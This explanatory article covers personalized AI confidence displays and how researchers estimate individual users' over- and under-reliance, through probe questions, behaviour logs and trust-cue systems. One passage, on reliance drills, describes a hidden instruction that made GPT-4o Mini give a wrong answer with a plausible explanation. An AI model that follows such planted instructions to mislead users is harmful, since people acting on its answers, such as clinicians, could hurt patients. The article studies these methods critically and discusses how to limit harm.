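# Personalized AI confidence displays tailored to individual users' reliance habits

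## Confidence displays and why people use them differently

A personalized confidence display shows how sure an AI system is of an answer, in a form that depends on the user. It is meant to address the problem that people can respond differently to the same confidence level. In this example, two clinicians, Dr Ames and Dr Boyd, examine the same image of a skin lesion. An AI decision aid, a program that suggests an answer and leaves the decision to a person, gives both of them the same diagnosis with 80% confidence, but both had initially leaned towards a different one. Ames nearly always switches to the aid's diagnosis and does so here, while Boyd rarely switches and doesn't this time.

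*Model confidence* is the probability the AI system assigns to its answer being right. *Displayed confidence* is the figure or wording the user sees. A designer can show model confidence unchanged, turn it into a word such as "high", or alter it, so an 80% on the screen may not be the system's own estimate.

A model's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the model is right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a calibrated model that forecasts an 80% chance of rain, where it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast. If it rains on only 70% of the days with a 90% forecast, the model is overconfident, as modern neural networks commonly are. Calibration describes a model's accuracy over many answers, so even a perfectly calibrated 80% doesn't show whether the model is right about a particular lesion.

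*Trust* is an attitude, the belief that the AI will help, while *reliance* is behaviour, whether people follow the AI's advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses, participants reported lower average trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

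*Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers measure these errors in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which only compared the user's final answer with the advice. This comparison includes cases where the user had already reached the same answer alone, and in those cases researchers cannot tell whether the advice had any influence. A stricter method records the user's own answer before showing the advice and looks only at cases where the two conflict.

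### One hundred disagreements

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, the clinician initially chooses one and the aid recommends the other. The aid is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Ames and Boyd cannot tell good advice from bad, so Ames accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong recommendations, and Boyd accepts 10% of both. Their colleague Dr Cole can usually tell which recommendations are right.

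| Clinician | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | Correct final diagnoses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 72 | 18 | 8/80 = 10% | 18/20 = 90% | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| Boyd | 8 | 2 | 72/80 = 90% | 2/20 = 10% | 8 + 18 = 26 |
| Cole | 72 | 2 | 8/80 = 10% | 2/20 = 10% | 72 + 18 = 90 |

If a supervisor persuades Ames to be more sceptical and accept only half of all recommendations, Ames's over-reliance rate drops from 90% to 50%, but the under-reliance rate climbs from 10% to 50%. If *a* is the share of right advice that a person accepts and *b* is the share of wrong advice they accept, then under-reliance is 1 − *a*, over-reliance is *b*, and their sum is 1 − (*a* − *b*). For Ames and Boyd, *a* equals *b*, so each person's two error rates add up to 100% however willing they are to accept advice. Both errors can fall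 together only if a person gets better at telling right advice from wrong, which widens the gap between *a* and *b*.

Ames still makes more correct diagnoses than Boyd, 74 compared with 26, because the aid is right in four disagreements out of five. Boyd would do better by accepting more advice, even without learning to judge it. Whether accepting more advice is worthwhile depends on how accurate the aid is and how much each kind of mistake harms the patient.

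Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separated willingness from discrimination in real data. They pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from identifying skin cancer to identifying deepfakes. When people began with a different answer from the AI's, they rejected its correct advice 66% of the time (under-reliance) and adopted its wrong advice 20% of the time (over-reliance). This pattern is much closer to Boyd's than to Ames's.

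Berger and colleagues analysed such rates with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that gives two measures. The first, *d′*, is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, with zero meaning not at all. The second, *c*, is the person's general leaning, which is negative for people inclined to accept advice and positive for people inclined to reject it. Ames and Boyd both have a *d′* of zero, with *c* at −1.28 and +1.28. Cole has a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of zero. The pooled rates of 34% and 80% give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people in these experiments were reluctant to accept advice and also poor at telling when they should. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so accepting more advice would by itself have improved accuracy.

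The 80-to-20 split in the table somewhat favors the aid. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right in 77% of all cases, but in only about 62% of cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

Groups of clinicians differ widely in how often they defer to AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 86% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who disagreed with the AI accepted its recommendation 79% of the time, ranging from 66% among professors to 84% among senior residents.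 The two studies used different tasks and AI aids, so the gap between 10% and 79% can't be read as a difference in personality.

The best-known figures on individuals come from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), in which 138 radiologists each assessed eight chest X-rays and received wrong advice on two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. On the two cases with wrong advice, 27.5% of the radiologists were wrong both times and 28.3% were right both times. This split is weak evidence of lasting differences between people, because two cases per person are very few. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of erring on each case, about a quarter would have got both wrong and about a quarter both right by luck alone. Measuring one person's tendency reliably would take many more cases.

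### When the display misleads everyone

A display can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if its confidence figure is higher for the right ones. Two sets of experiments tested displays that failed to do this, and everyone in a group saw the same fault.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group of 42, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

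Only 28.6% of participants with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, but both groups' behaviour still shifted. Li and colleagues call switching to a wrong AI answer "misuse" and failing to switch to a right one "disuse". The misuse rate was 41.3% with the overconfident AI and 28.2% with the calibrated one, and the disuse rate was 83.3% with the underconfident AI and 73.0% with the calibrated one. Advice from the calibrated AI raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident AI. The differences between groups are safer to rely on than the absolute rates, because the calibrated group's overall adoption rate of 57% does not fit with misuse and disuse rates of 28% and 73% if all three are shares of the same disagreements.

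In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on the practice tasks. This time about three quarters recognised the miscalibration. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were exactly as accurate as before. The warning made them more sceptical of both wrong and right advice, which is the trade-off shown in the table.

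Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied the AI's stated confidence within each person's session. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot solved about 26%. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer (right with high confidence, or wrong with low). On seven it was the reverse, and on five it was medium.

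Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label was fitting, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. Misleading labels also increased both kinds of reliance error. The researchers' index of accepting wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and their index of rejecting correct advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. Participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice, and this difference in ratings was larger than the difference between advice with fitting labels and advice with misleading ones.

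Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but they apply the word case by case, which is a stricter standard than matching frequencies. An aid that is right 70% of the time and shows 70% on every answer is calibrated in the frequency sense, but its display doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad ones. The experiment is therefore evidence for the value of a display that separates right answers from wrong ones. However, every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

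### One figure, several readings

Both experiments report averages over people who may have interpreted the display differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence displays and heard at least four interpretations. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that matched the cited source. One participant believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so no further checking was needed, while another used the figure to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews cannot show how common each interpretation is, but they show that the same display can lead one person to check an answer and another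 to accept it unchecked.

Even people who agree on what a probability means may give it more or less weight than its stated value when making a decision. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the weighting parameter that Nizri and colleagues took from a study of US respondents, a stated 80% carries about the weight of 68%, though the parameter varies from person to person. In Nizri and colleagues' experiments on rain forecasts and loan approvals, calibrating the model did not by itself bring people's decisions into line with its predictions.

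Users also compare the displayed confidence with how sure they already feel. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that overconfident people dismiss correct recommendations and underconfident people accept wrong ones. So 80% may look low to Boyd and high to Ames, even if both understand what it means. When Ma and colleagues helped participants judge their own accuracy better, under-reliance fell but over-reliance did not.

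There is little evidence that a short questionnaire could tell clinicians like Ames from clinicians like Boyd. Küper and colleagues found that a general inclination to trust technology was associated with more reliance, and longer medical experience with less, but both effects were small. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the traits they measured predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice. To treat the two clinicians differently, a system would probably have to learn about them from their own decisions.

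A personalized system would try to learn a user's *reliance habit*, the tendency to over-rely or under-rely on the AI in a given kind of task. The second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why this would be useful. A warning about overconfidence helps Ames, who accepts too much of the AI's advice, but harms Boyd, who already rejects too much of it. A display designed for everyone has to give the warning to both of them or to neither. If people misread the same display in different ways, a system could show Ames a warning and Boyd an explanation of the diagnosis, or perhaps show them different confidence figures instead of the same 80%.

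## Measuring one person's reliance habit

A system that tailors its display needs a *reliance estimate*, an inference about a user's reliance habit from their past behaviour. The estimate helps only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, which depends on what causes it. Suppose Dr Ames follows the aid's advice all Monday morning. If Ames defers to computers on every task and every day, the habit is a trait, and the system could measure it once. If Ames deferred because of a bad night's sleep, it is a state, and the system would have to measure it again each day. If Ames deferred because skin lesions are hard to read, the habit belongs to the task, and the system would have to measure it again for each kind of work.

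### Trait, state or task

The main evidence for a trait comes from two experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a doctor treating fictional aliens. For each alien, they used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out which medicine fitted best. A second medicine could also work but treat fewer of the symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined a person's over-reliance rate as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that matched the person's answer, and called the half of the sample with the higher rates "overreliers".

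In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Being an overrelier in the first ten minutes predicted being one in the last ten, with or without a timer on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues concluded that over-reliance was stable during the study and described it as an individual trait. They report the strength of the link only as a test statistic. If overreliers and non-overreliers were equal in number, the statistics from both experiments imply that roughly 67% to 71% of people stayed in the same group, compared with 50% by chance. About three in ten therefore changed groups, but some of those changes must be noise because each half of the session contained only a handful of bad recommendations.

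Their smaller experiment, with 159 people, found some contrary evidence. It alternated five-minute shifts with and without a timer. When a person's first shift had a timer, over-reliance in that shift predicted over-reliance in the next three. When the first shift had no timer, over-reliance in it did not predict later over-reliance (p = 0.64). The researchers attribute this to people changing how they use the AI once they have felt time pressure, which would make the habit partly a response to working conditions. But each shift included only about five or six puzzles, and the AI's first two recommendations were always the best ones. That leaves one or two informative cases per person, too few to distinguish a changed habit from a badly measured one.

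A year later, the same group was more cautious in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). They suggest that the tendency may depend on the task, the form of the assistance and how willing the person is to engage that day, and conclude that a system should relearn it whenever someone starts a new task. The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests, because the earlier data cover only 20 minutes on one kind of puzzle, which is too short to distinguish a trait from a mood. Neither study brought anyone back on another day or gave them a different task.

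Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) tested the same people twice, though with advice from a human rather than an AI. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, 39 healthy adults played 153 rounds of a lottery game with a recorded adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading, then played it again two weeks later. The researchers compared the two sessions with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gets the same score both times and close to 0 when the scores show no lasting differences between people. The correlation for how often a person followed the advice was below 0.5, which they class as poor. Simulations of players with fixed habits showed that much of the inconsistency in the study's model-based measures was measurement noise. Part of the rest may come from real fluctuations in the person. Advice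 from an AI with steady accuracy might produce more repeatable behaviour than advice from someone whose intentions keep shifting, but no comparable retest with an AI supports this.

Reliance also depends on skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A radiologist who appears to over-rely on AI in the first year of training may therefore appear to do so less ten years later, even if their attitude to computers hasn't changed. Another review, *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, concludes from research on algorithmic advice that resistance to AI is "neither universal nor stable"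 and depends on expertise, the kind of task and the errors a person has already seen. An estimate of a clinician's reliance when assessing skin lesions is therefore weak grounds for changing what that clinician is shown when reading a chest X-ray.

### Why ordinary use reveals so little

A system could watch Ames at work and count mistakes, but most cases would not add to the count. When Ames and the aid independently reach the same diagnosis, the case provides no evidence about reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) excluded all such cases when measuring reliance in *Adjust for Trust* because users almost always kept their answer.

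Disagreements are informative only when someone later establishes the right answer. If Ames's diagnosis matches the aid's and both are wrong, nobody may notice for months.

Suppose Ames initially disagrees with the aid in 25 of every 100 cases. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. At that rate, the aid would be wrong in nine or ten of the 25. If Ames accepted the wrong advice in five of ten such cases, Ames's true rate of accepting wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. So even 100 cases with confirmed diagnoses would not show whether Ames over-relies rarely or most of the time.

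### Probe questions

A *probe question* has a known answer, and the system deliberately shows wrong advice on it to see whether the user accepts it. There is then no need to wait for a natural error or a confirmed diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues tested the idea in the first experiment of their 2025 paper, using the alien puzzles and a 20-minute timer. They recruited 207 people and excluded 52 who failed the practice questions and eight who answered suspiciously fast or slowly, which left 147.

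During the first ten minutes, every fourth question, starting with the third, was a probe in which the AI gave a wrong recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of probe. The puzzle was either easy or hard, though both looked much the same, and the recommendation appeared either at the start or after the participant had given a first answer. Participants did not know which questions were probes and got no feedback.

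After one, two and three probes, people's answers improved the prediction of who was an overrelier beyond what response time, general agreement with the AI and personality could predict. Easy probes worked better than hard ones (p = 0.015 after two probes), as the researchers had expected. A wrong recommendation on an easy puzzle mainly catches people who are not checking, while one on a hard puzzle also catches many careful people. The timing of the advice made no significant difference, although easy probes with late advice did slightly better than the other kinds. After two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, the classifier put 92% of people in the right group. Adding response time, agreement with the AI or personality scores did not change this figure.

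This figure depends on how "overrelier" was defined. The term again meant anyone in the upper half of the sample for accepting bad advice, so half the participants would have received the label even if everyone had been fairly careful. Accepting the second-best medicine also counted as accepting bad advice, though a person who checks that a recommendation works, and then moves on, will often accept it.

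The answers used to make the prediction also overlap with those used to check it. In their introduction, Swaroop and colleagues describe the 92% as a prediction of over-reliance on "subsequent trials", but according to their methods section, they calculated each person's rate from all questions in the first half of the study, including the probes. The timings they report allow a rough estimate of the overlap. Participants answered the third probe, which was question 11, after about eight minutes, so by ten minutes a typical person had answered 14 or 15 questions, including three probes. About two thirds of the other questions came with AI advice, and about two fifths of that advice was second-best or wrong, which adds about three cases. The classifier therefore used two of the roughly six answers that determined the label it was predicting.

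Overlap of this size noticeably inflates accuracy. If all participants had accepted or rejected bad advice by tossing a coin, knowing two of the six tosses would still place about 66% of them in the right half. The reported 92% is well above that, so the probes do seem to pick up a real difference between people. But the 92% measures how well two answers summarise a ten-minute stretch that includes them. A system that tailors its display needs to predict what the user will do afterwards. The closest evidence for that comes from the earlier study, which based its prediction on ordinary questions and found that 67% to 71% of participants stayed in the same group.

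The figure also comes from a small sample. It appears to be the result for the best of the four kinds of probe, which about 37 people would have seen. The researchers don't report checking the classifier's accuracy on new participants.

Probes of this kind also measure only one of the two reliance errors, accepting wrong advice. In the earlier table of 100 disagreements, Boyd and Cole each accept 10% of wrong advice, so both would usually reject a planted error, and the classifier would put them in the same group. But Boyd also rejects 90% of right advice, while Cole rejects only 10%. To tell them apart, a system would need to ask questions with known answers and show right advice when the user's first answer is wrong, which requires no false advice.

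### What two answers can establish

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person is an overrelier after a few probes. Assume that half of all users are overreliers, that they accept a planted error 80% of the time, and that everyone else accepts one 20% of the time. Assume also that a person's answer to one probe doesn't affect their answer to the next. If a user accepts two planted errors, the probability is

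(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 94%.

| Answers to two probes | Share of all users | Probability of being an overrelier |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both errors | 34% | 94% |
| Accepts one | 32% | 50% |
| Rejects both | 34% | 6% |

If a user accepts one planted error and rejects the other, their classification is exactly as uncertain as before the test. About a third of users get this mixed result. If the system guesses for them, it classifies 80% of all users correctly, the same as after a single probe. The second probe helps by showing which users the system should not personalize for yet. A third probe would raise the overall figure to about 90%. For two probes to reach 92%, overreliers would have to accept 92% of planted errors and everyone else only 8%, assuming one group still accepts them as often as the other rejects them.

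The result also depends on the share of overreliers assumed at the start. Swaroop and colleagues split their sample in half, but a hospital's clinicians may not divide evenly. If only 10% were overreliers, two acceptances would imply a 64% probability that a clinician was one, and the system would be wrong about more than a third of the people it flagged.

An estimate also becomes less reliable over time if habits change. Suppose seven people in ten keep their habit from one period to the next and the other three switch. Without new data, a 94% probability that a person has a particular habit then falls to about 68% one period later. This matters most for a system that stores the estimate between sessions.

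### The price of planted errors

Each probe gives false advice to someone who came for help. Players lose a few points when this happens in a game about aliens, but in a clinic Ames might act on the false advice.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such tests as a routine workplace exercise and compares them with phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. In the paper's demonstration, a hidden instruction was enough to make GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, give the wrong answer, with a plausible explanation, to a question about a heart sound that it typically got right without the instruction. The comparison with phishing is limited because a fake email can be harmless even if an employee falls for it, whereas a fake diagnosis is harmless only if someone intervenes before it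 affects the patient.

Hunter and colleagues therefore want investigators to be confident that they can stop a drill before it causes harm, and to correct any damage afterwards. A manager could keep drills away from emergencies, or doctors could have the right to suspend them. They consider live drills too dangerous under any conditions in some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, and would allow drills for those settings only in a separate training environment. That protects the public but weakens the measurement, because people may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake. Swaroop and colleagues raise the similar problem that doctors would know when a patient was fake.

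Drills can also change the habit they measure. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose to users after each drill. For someone like Boyd, learning that an error was planted would confirm the suspicion that already leads Boyd to reject good advice.

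Planting errors to test a user's reliance can make a confidence display miscalibrated. Suppose an aid's answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. If its designers replace one in ten of those answers with a planted error and leave the figure unchanged, only 72% of the answers marked 80% will be right. Showing a low figure on the planted errors would avoid this, but it would also warn the user and spoil the test.

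### Estimates without planted errors

A questionnaire would be the simplest substitute, since it needs no false advice and no record of past decisions. But the personality traits that predict over-reliance have differed between studies, even within the same research group. The 2024 experiments by Swaroop and colleagues found only marginal links. In their first 2025 experiment, overreliers scored lower on Openness and on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. In the second, with 526 people, neither difference was significant, but overreliers scored higher on Agreeableness and lower on both Neuroticism and actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider other opinions. The researchers had not measured actively open-minded thinking before and regard it as promising.

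Other studies pick out some of the same traits. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which people with a high need for cognition more often rejected a chatbot's faulty answers. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, older people and those who scored higher on Openness relied less on AI advice. People's confidence in their first answer also mattered. Each extra point on a 100-point scale lowered the chance of switching to the AI's answer by about half a percentage point, so a person who felt 50 points surer would be roughly 25 percentage points less likely to switch. This confidence can change from one question to the next, and a fixed personality score misses that variation.

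Asking people how much they trust the AI works somewhat better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendations, which means the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people. Following recommendations is also different from over-relying on them, since many of the recommendations people follow are right.

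Computer logs are another source of evidence. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with a chatbot. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and scored each person by how much those errors affected the finished work. When planning a trip, heavy overreliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while others did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. When ranking survival equipment, heavy overreliers went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, while others read it once and then ranked the items themselves.

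These signs depend on the task. Overreliers pasted frequently in trip planning and switched repeatedly between windows in the ranking task, so a detector built for one task might fail on the other. Some signs are also ambiguous. One group of overreliers hesitated for a long time before questioning the chatbot but still accepted its answer, so a pause doesn't prove careful checking. Liu and colleagues still needed planted errors to identify the behaviour associated with over-reliance. Their method could spare later users these probes, but only if the patterns hold for new people, and they have not yet tested live detection.

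Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of a session. In their experiments, people answered 30 questions with an AI's help, learned the right answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers built five estimators of these ratings, using 45 sessions to fit them and another 30 to test them.

They also used the F1 score to measure how well each estimator detected moments of high and low trust. F1 combines precision, the share of the estimator's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect detector scores 1. Suppose trust is high at 40 of 200 moments, and an estimator flags 40 moments, 20 of them correctly. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5. An estimator that simply flagged all 200 moments would score 0.33.

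| What the estimator uses | Correlation with reported trust (test sessions) | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own accuracy so far | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Running score of the AI's right and wrong answers | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| The same score, weighted by displayed confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
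| Regression model that predicts each change in trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

The best correlation was about 0.51, and no F1 score exceeded 0.5. A display that relied on these estimators would give many warnings at the wrong moments and miss many moments when a warning was needed. The regression model had the highest correlation but was among the weaker detectors of high trust, so a model that tracks the general rise and fall of trust can still miss the extremes that call for a warning.

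The four simpler estimators depend on knowing whether the AI's earlier answers were right. The experiment revealed this after every question, but a clinic often can't. The estimators also ignore whether the user followed the AI's earlier advice. Including that might improve them, though trust would still be hard to track if, as Srinivasan and Thomason argue, it shifts with each new interaction. Their experiments on adapting the AI's help to trust used the ratings participants gave after each question instead of an estimate.

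## Warnings and explanations triggered by too much or too little trust

The mildest form of tailoring keeps the displayed confidence the same for everyone but adds a warning or explanation for some users. Dr Ames and Dr Boyd would both see 80%, but Ames might also get a warning and Boyd an argument for the diagnosis. Designers need a rule for who gets which message and when. The earliest rules used only users' most recent choices.

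### Warnings based on recent choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, studied people who decide whether to hand a task to a machine before they see its answer. Their method uses three probabilities. *P*auto is the chance that the machine succeeds, *P*man is the chance that the user succeeds alone, and *P*trust is the user's own guess at *P*auto. If *P̂*man is the user's guess at their own chance, then:

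- over-trust means *P*trust > *P̂*man while *P*man > *P*auto
- under-trust means *P*trust < *P̂*man while *P*man < *P*auto

A system can't observe how accurate users think they and the machine are, but it can infer which estimate is higher, because someone who hands over a task presumably expects the machine to do it better. To identify over-trust or under-trust, designers also have to know how accurate the machine and the user really are. Over-trust in this sense means handing over a task that the user was more likely to get right, even if the machine happens to succeed. Over-reliance occurs only when the machine is wrong.

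Okamura and Yamada tested the method in an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint on a road, participants either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy dropped to 50%. People who inspected the photographs themselves were still right more than 80% of the time. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

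During the storm, the program flagged the choice whenever a participant chose automatic inspection. If it flagged the latest choice and at least one of the two before it, the participant got a warning, which the researchers call a *trust calibration cue*. Depending on the group, the cue was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no cue.

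The researchers recruited 194 people and analysed the 116 who completed at least 15 checkpoints. Without a cue, people inspected 15% of the checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm. This change was not significant, even though the indicator showed the drone's decline. With the written cue, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The other three cues raised it to between 37% and 42%. In the storm, the group with the written cue got 72% of inspections right, compared with 60% for the group without cues. Accuracy didn't differ significantly across the five groups, but the written cue significantly improved *d′*, which here measures how well people and drone together told damaged roads from sound ones.

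These results show that a plain sentence can change behaviour when a reliability indicator doesn't. They are weaker evidence that detecting over-trust in individuals helps. No group got the same sentence at random or fixed times, so the benefit may have come from the message more than from its timing. The program also had little to infer about each person, because it treated the drone as worse than every participant throughout the storm and only had to detect who kept using it.

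*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a second experiment, which tested the written cue against both over-trust and under-trust with 70 people. When good weather turned bad, manual inspection rose from 19% to 50% with the cue and from 23% to 28% without it. Other participants started in the storm and needed to hand over more work once the sky cleared. Their manual inspection fell from 45% to 22% with the cue and from 46% to 32% without it. Okamura and Yamada count this as a success against under-trust because only the drop with the cue was statistically significant. But the two groups ended up just ten percentage points apart, and chance could easily produce that gap with 14 people in one group and 21 in the other.

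The method also responds late, because a person must make at least two poor choices before the first warning. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) makes this criticism and argues for predicting over-trust before it affects a decision.

### Predicting what a cue will do

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built a system called Pred-RC that makes such a prediction. Its cue is the AI's confidence figure, which Pred-RC either shows or withholds but never alters. Before each task, a neural network trained on other people's choices looks at the user's history and predicts how likely the user is to hand the task to the AI, once with the figure on the screen (*r*with) and once without it (*r*without). Pred-RC then compares both predictions with *p*, the AI's chance of success:

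gap with the cue = |*r*with − *p*|

gap without the cue = |*r*without − *p*|

Pred-RC shows the figure if doing so would shrink the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance that the user hands over the task by more than a threshold set by the designers. In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would hand over the task with the figure and a 34.9% chance without it. Showing the figure would cut the gap from 50.5 points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

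Participants had to transcribe 60 images of distorted characters, choosing each time whether to do it themselves or leave it to the AI. The AI read one style of image correctly 90% of the time and two other styles never. Fukuchi and Yamada first collected choices from 151 people who saw the confidence figure at random, and the network learned to predict such choices with 81.6% accuracy. Another 52 people then used Pred-RC. When the figure appeared at random, people made worse choices the less often they saw it. With Pred-RC, choices stayed about as good even when the figure rarely appeared.

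Pred-RC therefore reduced interruptions without making decisions worse, which would be useful for a robot that has to speak its confidence aloud. The experiment doesn't show that it works better than displaying the confidence figure every time. The comparison group also came from the earlier round of data collection, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The network's prediction can be wrong about an individual user. One participant gave the first three images to the AI, saw it fail on all of them, and typed in the fourth by hand. The fifth image was in a style that the AI usually read well. The network predicted a 96% chance that the participant would give it to the AI with or without seeing the confidence figure, so Pred-RC withheld the figure. The participant typed the answer by hand again. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned how most people respond to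 images with a blue background and gave too little weight to what this participant had just seen.

Pred-RC's target is also questionable. The method is designed to make the chance that a person uses the AI equal to the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI succeeds 70% of the time and the user 50%. Always using the AI gives 70% success, but using it 70% of the time gives only 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that Pred-RC does not account for the user's own ability, as the earlier inequalities did.

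### Comparing two trust scores

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. The human score, *H*, estimates how much the user trusts the chatbot, based mostly on whether the user accepts each answer and partly on the user's ratings. The machine score, *M*, estimates how much the chatbot deserves trust, and it rises or falls with evidence about the chatbot's answers. The system compares the gap, *H* − *M*, with a threshold of 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. A gap above the threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap below the negative of the threshold counts as under-trust.

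In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered *M* to 0.492 while the participant's *H* stayed at 0.876. The gap of 0.384 was more than six times the threshold. In such cases, a message asks the user to verify the output, and the design also calls for an extra instruction telling the language model to explain its uncertainty and limits. When the user trusts the system too little, the message says that the system generally performs well and that "You can rely on it to improve efficiency". The extra instruction in this case is to correct a flaw or explain the answer more fully.

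Fifteen people have used the system, over 144 steps. A hidden researcher judged the chatbot's performance and chose the extra instructions, so nobody has yet tested the full loop running by itself. The starting value of *M* was 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, while the participants' *H* started at 0.658 on average. All 15 sessions therefore opened in "under-trust", before the chatbot had answered any questions. A system that acts on this label would encourage people to rely on the chatbot without any evidence that it could do their task.

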